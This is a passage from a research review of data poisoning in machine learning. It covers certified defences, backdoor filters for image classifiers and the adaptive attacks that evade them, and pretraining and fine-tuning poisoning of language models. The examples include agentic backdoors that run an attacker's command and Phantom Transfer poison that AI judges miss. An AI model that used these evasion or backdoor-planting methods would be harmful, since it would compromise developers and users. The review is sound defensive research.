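Sosnin and colleagues measured the excess on a toy problem with 128 training examples, ten parameters and one flipped label. The ten ranges had a total width of 339.7 and took about two seconds to calculate. Calculating the whole training run exactly took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15.3, which is 22 times narrower. The researchers tried every possible label flip and confirmed that some flip reached each end of each exact range.

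On MNIST, the fast method produced certificates against label flipping in a few seconds. The researchers gave the time for a vote of 3,000 models as about 20 hours, although the training times that Levine and Feizi published imply 8 to 14 hours. But voting gave stronger guarantees in every test.

The method looks more useful for fine-tuning, where the defender may retrain only the last layer. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small network to detect an additional kind of abnormality in retinal scans, using batches of 6,000 scans. Fine-tuning was guaranteed to improve on the original network's accuracy as long as an attacker mislabelled fewer than about 600 scans in each batch. The guarantees against backdoors, which must also allow for changes to the scans that the finished model receives, were much weaker. Allowing for even very faint changes could push the guaranteed accuracy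 below 50% without any poisoned training data.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, removed the excess altogether. They wrote the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem, in which some variables are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the attacker alters a given example. As the solver runs, it finds stronger attacks and lowers the proven limit on the harm any attack can do. When the strongest attack found reaches that limit, the defender knows exactly how much harm the worst attack can do.

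So far this works only for tiny problems. The three datasets had 80 to 320 training examples, and every model was a single linear layer. On one dataset of 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only if the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. With larger budgets, it gave a valid upper bound but could not show that any attack reached it. Earlier range-based methods could not guarantee any correct answers on these problems, partly because each poisoned example matters more in a small dataset.

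Both methods assume that the defender fixes the starting parameters, the order of the examples and the training settings, and that poison cannot change them. Their guarantees apply only to that training run, so a provider who retrains with a different random seed must recalculate them.

### Limiting the attacker's time instead

Measuring an attacker's budget by the number of poisoned examples makes little sense if the attacker can produce them for almost nothing. A spammer who can send 45 emails can probably send 45,000. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) therefore measures the budget in time and places no limit on the number of examples. It defines an attack's earliness as how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and its duration as the time between the first and last poisoned examples.

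This defence suits a system that regularly retrains on new data. An email provider, for example, could train one spam filter on each month's mail and let the latest 24 filters vote. If an attack began eight months ago, it can have affected only the eight newest filters. Suppose the 16 older ones vote 13 to 3 that a message is legitimate. Even if all eight newer filters call it spam, the result is 13 to 11 and the message is delivered. This guarantee holds however many messages the attacker sent during those eight months.

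Limiting only an attack's duration gives the attacker more freedom. An eight-month attack could have happened at any time in the two years, so a certificate has to hold for every possible start date.

Wang and Feizi tested this on about 192,000 headlines from the news site HuffPost, which the models had to sort into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, they could certify a sizable share of the headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Even a single model trained on the latest month got only 54% of headlines right, and voting lowered accuracy only slightly. Voting also required little extra training, because the provider trains one new model a month and keeps the old ones.

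The method assumes that attackers cannot backdate their material. That is reasonable for email, where the provider records when each message arrives. But the owner of a website can put any date on a page, so a developer who crawls the web would have to use the date the crawler first fetched it. An attacker who was active throughout the two years would still have reached all 24 models.

### What a certificate leaves out

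A defence may still work when an attacker exceeds the certificate's budget, because the proofs assume the worst about every poisoned example. For example, 46 poisoned emails would change the result of the 171 to 80 vote only if each one reached a different model and switched its vote. A real attacker might need hundreds, but the defender cannot prove this and has to choose the budget without knowing how many accounts or websites the attacker controls.

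The definition of harm matters as much as the budget. A vote among the models can guarantee that poisoning within the budget won't change the answer for a given message, but that answer may be wrong even without any poison. These certificates also cover only the final label, so an attack that made a model less confident or easier to fool with misspelled words could fall outside them.

The proofs also leave a gap when the models share components. In the headline experiment, all the monthly models used the same pretrained language model, RoBERTa, to turn text into numbers. The label-flipping version of DPA likewise shares features learned from pictures that the defender assumes are clean. Poisoning a shared component could affect every model's vote, so the proof's limit on the number of affected models would no longer hold.

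### Certificates for language models

Text generation is harder to certify than classification for two reasons. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a certificate for the tenth token is useless if an attacker can change the third. There are also too many possible replies to check separately. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible 100-token replies, most of them harmless.

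Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, distinguish between stability, which guarantees that no attack within the budget can change the output, and validity, which guarantees that no such attack can produce a particular harmful output. When an assistant arranges a payment, for example, the customer cares little whether its message begins with "Sending" or "Transferring" and much more about who receives the money.

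Validity can be much easier to guarantee. Suppose 251 models vote on the next word, with 100 votes for one harmless word, 90 for another, 41 for a third and 20 for a harmful one. If the leader wins ties, six poisoned examples could put the second word ahead. To make the harmful word win, the attacker would have to move votes to it from both leading words until it passed them, which takes 51 examples if it loses ties.

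Using this approach, Ghitu and Wicker certified that an assistant's calls to outside software would stay valid even if an attacker changed up to 0.5% of the dataset. For models trained on human preferences between answers, they could certify stability for about eight tokens. The guarantees were stronger for models trained on example answers. Voting also cut the success rate of real backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

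This is the closest certificates have come to current language models, but it covers only the data used after pretraining. Some experiments used 20 versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. Every version has to run for every token, which causes a delay that the researchers describe as an open problem. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee.

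Nobody appears to have published a certificate that covers the pretraining data of a large language model. Simple voting could provide one, but it would need about 500 models in complete agreement to withstand the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. Each model would learn from only 0.2% of the data, or roughly 520 million tokens for their 13-billion-parameter model.

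## Experiments on image classifiers: filters, adaptive attacks and benchmarks

Koh and colleagues left open whether their attacks on linear classifiers would carry over to neural networks. Later work on image classifiers used different attacks but found much the same pattern, in which filters that catch nearly all the poison from known attacks can miss nearly all of it when the attacker designs the attack to evade them. Many of the attacks are also fragile, and defenders with a little trusted data have removed some backdoors that the filters missed.

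Most of these experiments concern backdoors. A backdoor's success rate is how often the model assigns images containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

### Filters that use the network's internal representation

A small patch in the corner of a photograph changes few pixels, so the picture hardly looks unusual. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, note that standard outlier detection fails when applied directly to the images. But a neural network converts each picture into a shorter list of numbers, its internal representation, and uses that to choose a class. Poisoned pictures may stand out in this representation even if their pixels look ordinary.

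Two well-known filters from 2018 rely on this. Both start by training a network on all the data, including any poison. Suppose an attacker has added a trigger to pictures of trucks and dogs and labelled them "bird". The defender collects the network's representations of everything labelled "bird", both real birds and poison.

Spectral signatures, a method by Tran, Li and Madry, finds the direction in which these representations vary most and scores each picture by how far out it lies in that direction:

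$$s(x) = \big((r(x)-\mu)^\top v\big)^2$$

Here $r(x)$ is the picture's representation, $\mu$ is the average for its class and $v$ is the direction of greatest variation. The defender discards a fixed share of the pictures, those with the highest scores, and trains a new network on the rest. As with the robust averages described earlier, poisoned pictures whose representations all shift the same way increase the variation in that direction. If the bird pictures vary most for a reason unrelated to the poison, such as sky or foliage in the background, the filter scores them along the wrong direction.

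Activation clustering, by Chen and colleagues, splits the training examples in each class into two groups, putting examples with similar representations together. If the groups are clearly distinct, the defender discards the smaller one and retrains the model.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, give two reasons why a network's internal representations of poisoned images usually differ from those of clean ones. To classify a truck as a bird, the network must respond to the trigger strongly enough to override the rest of the image. Recognising the trigger is also almost a separate task from recognising birds, so the network is unlikely to learn similar representations for the two.

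### Attacks that remove the separation

Qi and colleagues then designed two attacks that weaken this separation by making the network rely on a picture's ordinary contents as well as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, they compared the new attacks with six existing ones by testing them against four filters that all depend on the separation.

| Filter | Poison removed, six existing attacks | Poison removed, two adaptive attacks | Backdoor success after filtering, existing attacks | Backdoor success after filtering, adaptive attacks |
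|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 10–13% | 1–96% | 62–93% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 1–95% | 76–98% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 1–88% | 78–98% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 0–7% | 1–8% | 69–95% |

The most informative result is for SPECTRE, which uses robust statistics, an approach that Koh and colleagues had thought promising and wanted somebody to attack. SPECTRE stopped every existing attack while discarding almost no clean pictures, but it missed nearly all the poison from attacks that its designers had not anticipated. Activation clustering was much weaker even against the existing attacks. It found none of the poison from two of them, one of which dates from 2017, before the filter existed.

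The share of poison a filter removes is a poor predictor of how well the backdoor will work. Spectral signatures removed 88% of the poison from one existing attack, yet the backdoor still worked 72% of the time. Against another, removing 64% cut the success rate to 1%.

These attacks are more realistic than those of 2018 in one respect, because the attacker can prepare the poison without a copy of the victim's model or the rest of its training data. The adaptive attacks altered 300 and 450 of the 50,000 training pictures, compared with 150 for each existing attack. Using several times as much poison made them easier to catch, because the network then learned the trigger as a strong signal. Even with the smaller amounts, researchers who knew which pictures were poisoned could see some difference between those and the clean ones, which a better filter might be able to use.

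Like the 2018 experiments, these show that particular defences fail against particular attacks, not that every defence fails. They also do not show that an attacker could do the same in practice, because the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves and nobody checked the labels.

### Ordinary objects as triggers

The filters also had trouble with triggers that look like natural parts of a scene, a possibility Khaddaj and colleagues raised in their argument about natural features. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large photograph collections for objects that often appear alongside others, such as jeans, chairs, wheels and chain-link fences. They made these objects triggers by changing the labels of the photographs that contained them. With such a trigger, an attacker could put a chair in front of the camera instead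 of editing later images.

They tested four defences on six of these datasets. Activation clustering found 9.7% of the poisoned photographs, and spectral signatures found 65%. STRIP, which alters an image and checks how the model's answer changes, found 4%. Neural Cleanse, which searches a trained model for a small pattern that would push any picture into one class, identified the attacker's chosen class in 16% of the models.

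Spectral signatures flagged 65% of the poisoned photographs, but removing everything flagged and retraining reduced the backdoor's success by only about four percentage points. This is probably due in large part to the number of poisoned photographs, which made up about 20% of the training set. In a set of 10,000, the filter would have left around 700 of the 2,000 poisoned ones.

Few attackers could corrupt a fifth of a dataset. In one set of tests the backdoors worked 68% of the time and reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 79% to 72%, which a careful developer might notice. The poisoned photographs were also plainly mislabelled, so a person looking through the dataset could have found them. The study is good evidence that these four defences depend on artificial-looking triggers, but weaker evidence about what a real attacker could do undetected.

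### Several attackers at once

Researchers usually test one attack at a time, but a dataset collected from the web could contain poison from several people acting independently. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, put seven backdoors into CIFAR-10, affecting about 8% of its images, and six into the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, affecting about 10%. The models learned most of the backdoors at once, with average success rates of 81% on CIFAR-10 and 89% on GTSRB, and still classified 92% and 97% of clean images correctly.

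Existing defences did worse against the combined attacks than against single ones. After spectral signatures was applied, the attacks' average success rate was 46% on CIFAR-10, up from 22%, and 81% on GTSRB, up from 51%. Neural Cleanse had no effect, because it looks for a class that is unusually easy to reach with a small pattern, and no class stands out when attackers have targeted most of them. The attacks could also make one another more effective. A single-pixel trigger that almost never worked alone on GTSRB succeeded 93% of the time alongside the others, perhaps because another attack had made the network sensitive to the same corner of the image.

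Alex and colleagues proposed a defence called BaDLoss, which requires 250 trusted images. It records how the loss on each training image changes over 30 passes through the data, discards the 40% of images whose records least resemble those of the trusted ones, and retrains. This cut the backdoors' average success rate to 8% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on GTSRB, but lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points. One backdoor still worked 34% of the time on CIFAR-10, and one worked 49% of the time on GTSRB.

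BaDLoss is not a general solution. Against single attacks on GTSRB, it left an average attack success rate of 33%, compared with 10% for Neural Cleanse. It also discards 40% of the data, which may remove too many examples of rare classes. The researchers expect that an informed attacker could make poisoned images whose loss changes like that of clean images, but they did not test this.

### Attacks that fail when the training changes

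Attackers have to predict how the victim will train the model, and small mistakes can make an attack much less likely to succeed. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, re-created four published attacks on image classifiers, two targeted and two backdoor. In conditions close to those of the original papers, the attacks succeeded 69% to 92% of the time. The researchers then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

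The original tests of the two targeted attacks used a training algorithm called Adam. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for such models, were much harder to poison. Data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the training pictures, also made poisoning harder. Under these more typical conditions, the success rate of one attack fell from 92% to 51% and that of the other from 88% to 19%. Switching to a more common type of network reduced the success rate of one of the backdoor attacks from 69% to as little as 18%, though none of these changes was meant as a defence.

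Some of the supposedly clean-label attacks had also altered pictures so heavily that people would notice, and in one example a cat was unrecognisable. When the researchers set a stricter limit on how much each pixel could change, every attack became less effective.

These results weaken the case that poisoning image classifiers is easy, but only for the attacks tested. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* also provided standard tests, and newer attacks did better on them. According to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, an attack called gradient matching succeeded in 45 of 100 standard cases in which the victim trained a network from scratch. Its designers had accounted for data augmentation when making the poison. Another newer attack, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded in 86 of 100 cases in which the attacker knew the pretrained network the victim built on.

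### Hiding a backdoor and making it last

An attacker also has to decide how much poison to use. *Pick your Poison* argues that researchers have underestimated defences by studying backdoor detection separately from backdoor removal. More poison generally makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

The detector in that paper examines a finished model. Its score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, five poisoned pictures made a patch backdoor work 69% of the time, and the detector scored only 56%. With 20 pictures, the backdoor worked 99% of the time and the detector scored 80%.

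The defender can also repair a model, without knowing whether it is poisoned, by continuing to train it on trusted data. This training pushes the model's internal representation away from the old one while keeping the parameters close to their previous values. With 500 trusted pictures, or 1% of CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of all six published attacks in the comparison to 4% or less and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The six included both adaptive attacks by Qi and colleagues, which worked 94% and 100% of the time before the repair and almost never afterwards.

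On ImageNet, with 1% of the data trusted, the same two attacks still worked 44% and 48% of the time. The defender needed about 31,000 trusted pictures (2.5%) to bring the success rates of all six attacks down to 5% or less. Verifying that many pictures is a lot of work, though far less than verifying all 1.2 million in the full dataset.

The paper also describes an adaptive poisoning attack designed to defeat its own defences. The attack still succeeded at least 35% of the time after the repair, but the detector found it easily. The researchers found no poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and hard to remove. An attacker could achieve both by controlling the whole training process, which is model poisoning rather than data poisoning.

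This is some of the best evidence for the defender, but it covers only seven poisoning attacks. Each repair figure comes from a single run. Finding a backdoor is also only useful if the developer is able to discard or retrain the model. Repair was harder on CLIP, a larger model that learns from images and their captions. Completely removing a backdoor from CLIP could lower its accuracy by up to eight points, although the detector still reliably found the backdoor.

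### Which defences still do well

Several filters work well against attacks that were not designed to evade them. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* reports that spectral signatures reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 10%, and activation clustering reduced it to 11%. The paper's own defence, EPIC, reduced it to about 2%, while the network's accuracy fell from 95% to 92.5%. EPIC needs no trusted data. During training, it repeatedly drops pictures that would shift the network's parameters in a different direction from the other pictures.

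This can work because only about 8% of the poisoned pictures caused the attack to succeed when the victim trained from scratch, and those pictures tended to be isolated. To get past EPIC, an attacker would have to produce groups of effective poisons that push the model in the same direction. Grouping defeated the nearest-neighbour filter in Koh and colleagues' experiments. The EPIC paper predicts that it would be much harder here, but leaves the test to later work.

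Jin and colleagues reported similarly good results for their filter, which assumes that training on clean images does not improve a model's performance on poisoned ones, and vice versa. It cut the backdoor success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. It succeeded in 22 of 24 tests with small patches, while the next best defence succeeded in five.

That filter did badly in *SoK*, a broader comparison by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) that covered 15 defences and five published backdoor attacks in more than 3,000 experiments. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, a simple patch backdoor still worked 94% of the time after filtering. One possible reason is that each class has only 500 pictures. An attacker who poisons 5% of the dataset and gives all the poison the same label adds 2,500 poisoned pictures to that class, far outnumbering the real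 ones. The patch tests by Jin and colleagues had at most 1,000 poisoned pictures to 5,000 real ones.

The best defence in the comparison also changed with the dataset:

| Dataset | Defence that did best | Backdoor success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PDB, which changes the training process | Under 10% | About 99% |
| CIFAR-100 | NAD, which retrains a finished model | About 25% | Mid-60s to mid-70s |
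| ImageNet | MetaSift, which works on the data before training | 1% or less | 66–80% |

Abad and colleagues found that PDB and NAD could nearly eliminate patch-like triggers on CIFAR-100 but were less effective against a clean-label attack called Narcissus. Neither worked on ImageNet. MetaSift was the only defence that did, but on CIFAR-100 it left models with about 12% accuracy, even when the data wasn't poisoned. Spectral signatures usually preserved accuracy but left the backdoors active.

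Some of these failures may come from poor settings rather than poor methods. Abad and colleagues ran each defence on its default settings and accept that this probably made several look worse than they are. Results also depend on how researchers define success. In *Pick your Poison*, a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 still worked at least 95% of the time after NAD, perhaps because that study stopped every repair once it had lowered accuracy by two points.

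Testing has improved in at least one way. Cinà and colleagues found few adaptive attacks on the defences they surveyed in 2022, whereas Abad and colleagues report that about 58% of the 183 defence papers they reviewed consider one. (Their introduction contradicts this count by saying that this "almost never" happens.) But they also report that 73% of the defences had been tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and that only about 5% of papers reported how long the defence takes to run. Some of the defences in the comparison did not finish within ten hours.

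Results from a single run can also be misleading. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the backdoor's success rate varied widely for more than half of them. A defender who saw such a defence remove the backdoor once could not assume it would do so again after retraining.

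## Experiments on language models: how little poison is enough and what survives filtering

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison the language models they trained, whatever the size of the model. Their experiments, published in October 2025, were the largest on pretraining poison up to that point. A few hundred altered pictures make up close to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but a few hundred documents are a tiny share of a large language model's corpus, and it had seemed reasonable to expect the clean text to outweigh them.

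### Two hundred and fifty documents

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice as much text, to separate the effect of model size from that of clean data. The training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the researchers ran every combination three times.

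The planted behaviour was to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in the prompt. Gibberish is easy to measure in a model that has had no further training. Souly and colleagues used 300 test prompts to measure the perplexity (how unpredictable a text is) of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, while their text without the trigger stayed coherent. The attack failed with 100 documents.

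The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training for every model size. Halfway through training, large and small models had processed the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text, and the attack worked about equally well on both.

A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies from intermediate stages of training. The researchers resumed training from the halfway point, this time teaching the model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. Strings that only resembled the trigger rarely caused the switch. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training batch. Souly and colleagues suspect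 this is because a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, behaved similarly. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on general tests.

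No other team appears to have repeated the pretraining experiment at this scale, but three very different set-ups agreed, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. The figure of 250 is less certain than the pattern because it applies to one simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex ones may need more poison. They also leave open whether these backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

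### From a share to a count

Because the number of poisoned documents needed stays fixed as the corpus grows, a larger corpus doesn't give the protection it seemed to, and an attacker can tell how many documents to write without knowing the corpus's size. Souly and colleagues argue that larger models may even be easier targets, because their training corpora draw on more sources that an attacker could reach.

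Clean text probably fails to dilute a backdoor because it never contains the trigger, so it doesn't contradict the planted rule. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset some dilution. This cannot be the whole explanation, because changing the amount of clean text made little difference even when model size stayed the same.

This result is compatible with the lethal dose conjecture, which is about the best possible defence. Souly and colleagues used ordinary training with no defence, where every document can influence the same parameters. Under the conjecture, the best possible defence could tolerate more poison as the dataset grows. The 13-billion-parameter model had about 22 times as much training text as the 600-million-parameter one, so for a task of fixed difficulty such a defence might withstand about 22 times as many poisoned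 documents.

A developer could gain the extra tolerance by training several models separately and taking a vote among them. With 12 billion tokens, a developer can train one 600-million-parameter model, and 250 poisoned documents are enough to compromise it. With 260 billion tokens, the developer could train 21 such models on separate parts of the corpus. Each would receive about 12 of the 250 documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments, so the vote would probably be safe. But the developer would have 21 small models instead of one large one.

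General damage to a model does seem to depend on the share of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a poisoned model predicts clean text. For a share $\varepsilon$ of poison, they found that the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

$$\frac{\text{perplexity}_{\text{poisoned}}}{\text{perplexity}_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \;\approx\; C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

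Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent $a$ should normally equal 2 if the training objective is smooth enough. A small share of poison $\varepsilon$ moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. Because the loss on clean data is flat at its minimum, this move raises the loss only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so halving the share of poison would cut the damage to a quarter. In their pretraining runs, the exponent was not a whole number and changed with the model's size and the stage of training. They suggest that rare, extreme examples in the data could explain this, but for real language models they offer it only as a hypothesis. Either way, adding clean text to the corpus dilutes this kind of harm, although it did not dilute the backdoors.

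### What survives clean training

A backdoor planted in pretraining affects users only if it survives everything the developer does next. When Souly and colleagues gave the poisoned Pythia models at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining, the German backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how the poison had been spread through training, but the researchers had only three cases and drew no general rule. An earlier paper, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, found that a gibberish backdoor survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, though the larger models had been trained on less text than is usual for their size.

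*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) followed a backdoor through the whole process in agents, which are language models that take actions such as running commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command that would give the attacker control of the user's machine. The attacker could add text to the pretraining corpus but knew nothing about the later training.

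The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of those tokens, or about 500,000 short documents, far more than 250. They then turned each model into an agent using only clean data, first by fine-tuning it on example answers, then by training it on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

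They tested two kinds of trigger. The first is an unusual string, which has to reach the agent, for example through a web page that it reads. The second is ordinary text that already occurs on the intended victim's computer, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything further. They also compared two styles of poison, and the table gives the results for the more effective one.

| Model size and trigger | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
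|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ordinary text | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 4 billion parameters, unusual string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, ordinary text | – | – | 51.9% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, ordinary text | – | – | 13.1% |

Clean training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor from the largest model. The first stage of that training made the backdoor visible by teaching the model the format in which agents receive requests. Before then, the attack seldom worked, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model would have underestimated the danger.

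To get these percentages, Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once. They reason that an agent in use would meet the trigger many times. But an average success rate of about 8% per attempt could produce the headline figure of 92.7%, and a rate of about 0.35% could produce the figure for the unusual string.

In control tests, models trained without poison never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent. This is evidence that the poison and its trigger caused the behaviour. The poisoned models scored within one percentage point of unpoisoned models on tests of general capability, so such tests would not have revealed the attack.

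Success rose with model size in every configuration. But all three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so this experiment cannot show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share. The researchers also varied the amount of poison for the 4-billion-parameter model with the unusual string. In single runs, the success rate after reinforcement learning was 20.0% with 0.1% poison, 0.8% with 0.01% and 1.4% with 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents. The last two rates are too close to rank. The results suggest that reliably planting a harmful action that must survive several stages of training takes much more poison than reliably planting gibberish.

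Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would "need to have near-perfect recall", meaning that they would have to catch almost all the poison. The runs with little poison support this conclusion if the goal is to remove every trace of the backdoor. But a less than perfect filter could still help a great deal, since cutting the poison by 90% in those runs lowered the success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%. An attacker might respond by planting ten times as much. The researchers think it more practical to control what the agent does, for example by confining it to a restricted environment or asking a person to confirm risky commands.

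### Poison that filters could not recognise

Draganov and colleagues designed the Phantom Transfer experiments, first published in February 2026, to test poison against filters, which Hu and colleagues did not do. The attack targets fine-tuning and gives a model a favourable attitude to something the attacker chooses, such as a country or a politician. The poisoned examples are ordinary questions with short, harmless-looking answers that don't mention the target. The attack worked on models from several families, including GPT-4.1, and with data generated by either of two models.

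To measure success, the researchers asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite country, religion or leader and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 Mini under three of the strongest defences, next to a control in which the researchers removed 10% of the examples at random.

| Target | Random removal | AI judge told how the attack works | Another model paraphrases every answer | Classifier trained on real samples of the poison |
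|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues count random removal among their 11 defences, so they really tested ten. Their description of the best defences' effect as marginal understates paraphrasing, which cut the success rate by more than half for three of the four targets on this model, though it did less on the full GPT-4.1 and nothing for the United Kingdom. The classifier stopped the attack completely on one target, but no real defender would have samples of the poison to train it on. None of the filters from the image experiments (spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE) stopped the attack.

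Weak filters don't explain the failure, because the informed AI judge caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, with almost no false alarms. On Phantom Transfer, it flagged between 1% and 6% of the examples, similar to the share it would be expected to flag by mistake in clean data.

The main experiments favoured the attacker in one way: every example was poisoned, so whatever a filter removed, the rest was still 100% poison. Success depended on the share of poison, and in a separate test 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The low detection rates are therefore better evidence against the filters than the success rates after filtering. Ordinary clean answers can also pull a model's general attitude back towards neutrality, which is not the case for a backdoor. An attacker who can contribute only a few hundred examples to a large fine-tuning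 set should therefore expect much less from Phantom Transfer than from a backdoor.

The researchers also made a backdoored version, in which the attitude appeared only after a trigger and half the data was clean. It too survived the informed judge and paraphrasing. Checks on the finished model worked better against the plain attack. When the model was asked directly about its preferences, an AI judge reported that something was off in every case, compared with 30% for a clean model. These checks did much worse on the backdoored version, and an automated auditing tool could barely tell either kind of poisoned model from a clean one. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where data came from, checks on whole datasets, and audits of trained models. They called data-level defences "insufficient" in the title of an earlier version of their paper, but in the current version they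 say only that poisoning "can survive" them.

### Replication, and what whole datasets reveal

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced the attack in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They fine-tuned a smaller model on the published data for three targets, and it acquired all three attitudes. The attitudes transferred less strongly with full fine-tuning, which can adjust every parameter freely, than with low-rank adaptation, a more common method that needs less compute and restricts the changes to a few directions.

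Feng and colleagues found that such restrictions strengthened the attack, as did penalties on large changes. They had thought the restrictions might protect a model by limiting how much training can change it. Koh and colleagues had a similar result on Enron, where stronger regularisation made their poison more damaging. One explanation is that a restricted model cannot memorise each example separately, so it learns what the examples have in common, including the hidden attitude. A dataset that looks harmless after one trial run could therefore still do damage under different training settings.

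The poison may not be truly invisible. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and AI judges could often identify the target by reading the data. In a comment on *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier online post about the attack, a co-author reported a rougher test. The AI model Claude, told only that a dataset might be poisoned, named the right target for one of three datasets. A reader who also explained to Claude how such attacks work had apparently identified all three targets.

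The most systematic attempt at detection is Jürß and Liò's *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), which analyses a whole dataset at once. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract the numbers for a clean model's answer to the same question, and average the differences over the dataset. Averaging over thousands of answers can reveal a slant too slight to detect in one. They then find the 20 terms in a large vocabulary that are closest to this average.

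If the defender had a clean copy of the model that wrote the poison, a term related to the target appeared among the 20 in 97% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 7%. With other models as the reference, the figures were 57% and 11%. The method usually finds the general topic, such as religion, but cannot show whether the data favours or opposes it. Jürß and Liò tested only datasets that were entirely poisoned, so a mixed dataset would give a weaker signal. Even so, a warning about the whole dataset may be enough, because a developer can reject the dataset without working out which examples are bad.

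### Filters and repairs in other recent work

Other recent results on filters are mixed. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and an AI judge on fine-tuning data that contributors had poisoned to extract private information. Most set-ups caught none of the poison, and the best one missed most of it, because the poisoned examples read like ordinary material on the right subject. *GradSentry* (2026) takes a more promising approach, examining how each example would change the model. It relies on the premise that a poisoned example has to preserve normal behaviour and also teach a link between trigger and response, so its effect spreads over more directions than that of a clean example. An adaptive attacker would try to remove that difference.

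Some of the best results have come from repairing the model. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the defender plants several harmless backdoors in the training data, intended to make the model represent them and the attacker's backdoor in much the same way. The defender then uses 128 trusted examples to train the model to ignore the planted triggers, which should also remove the attacker's unknown backdoor.

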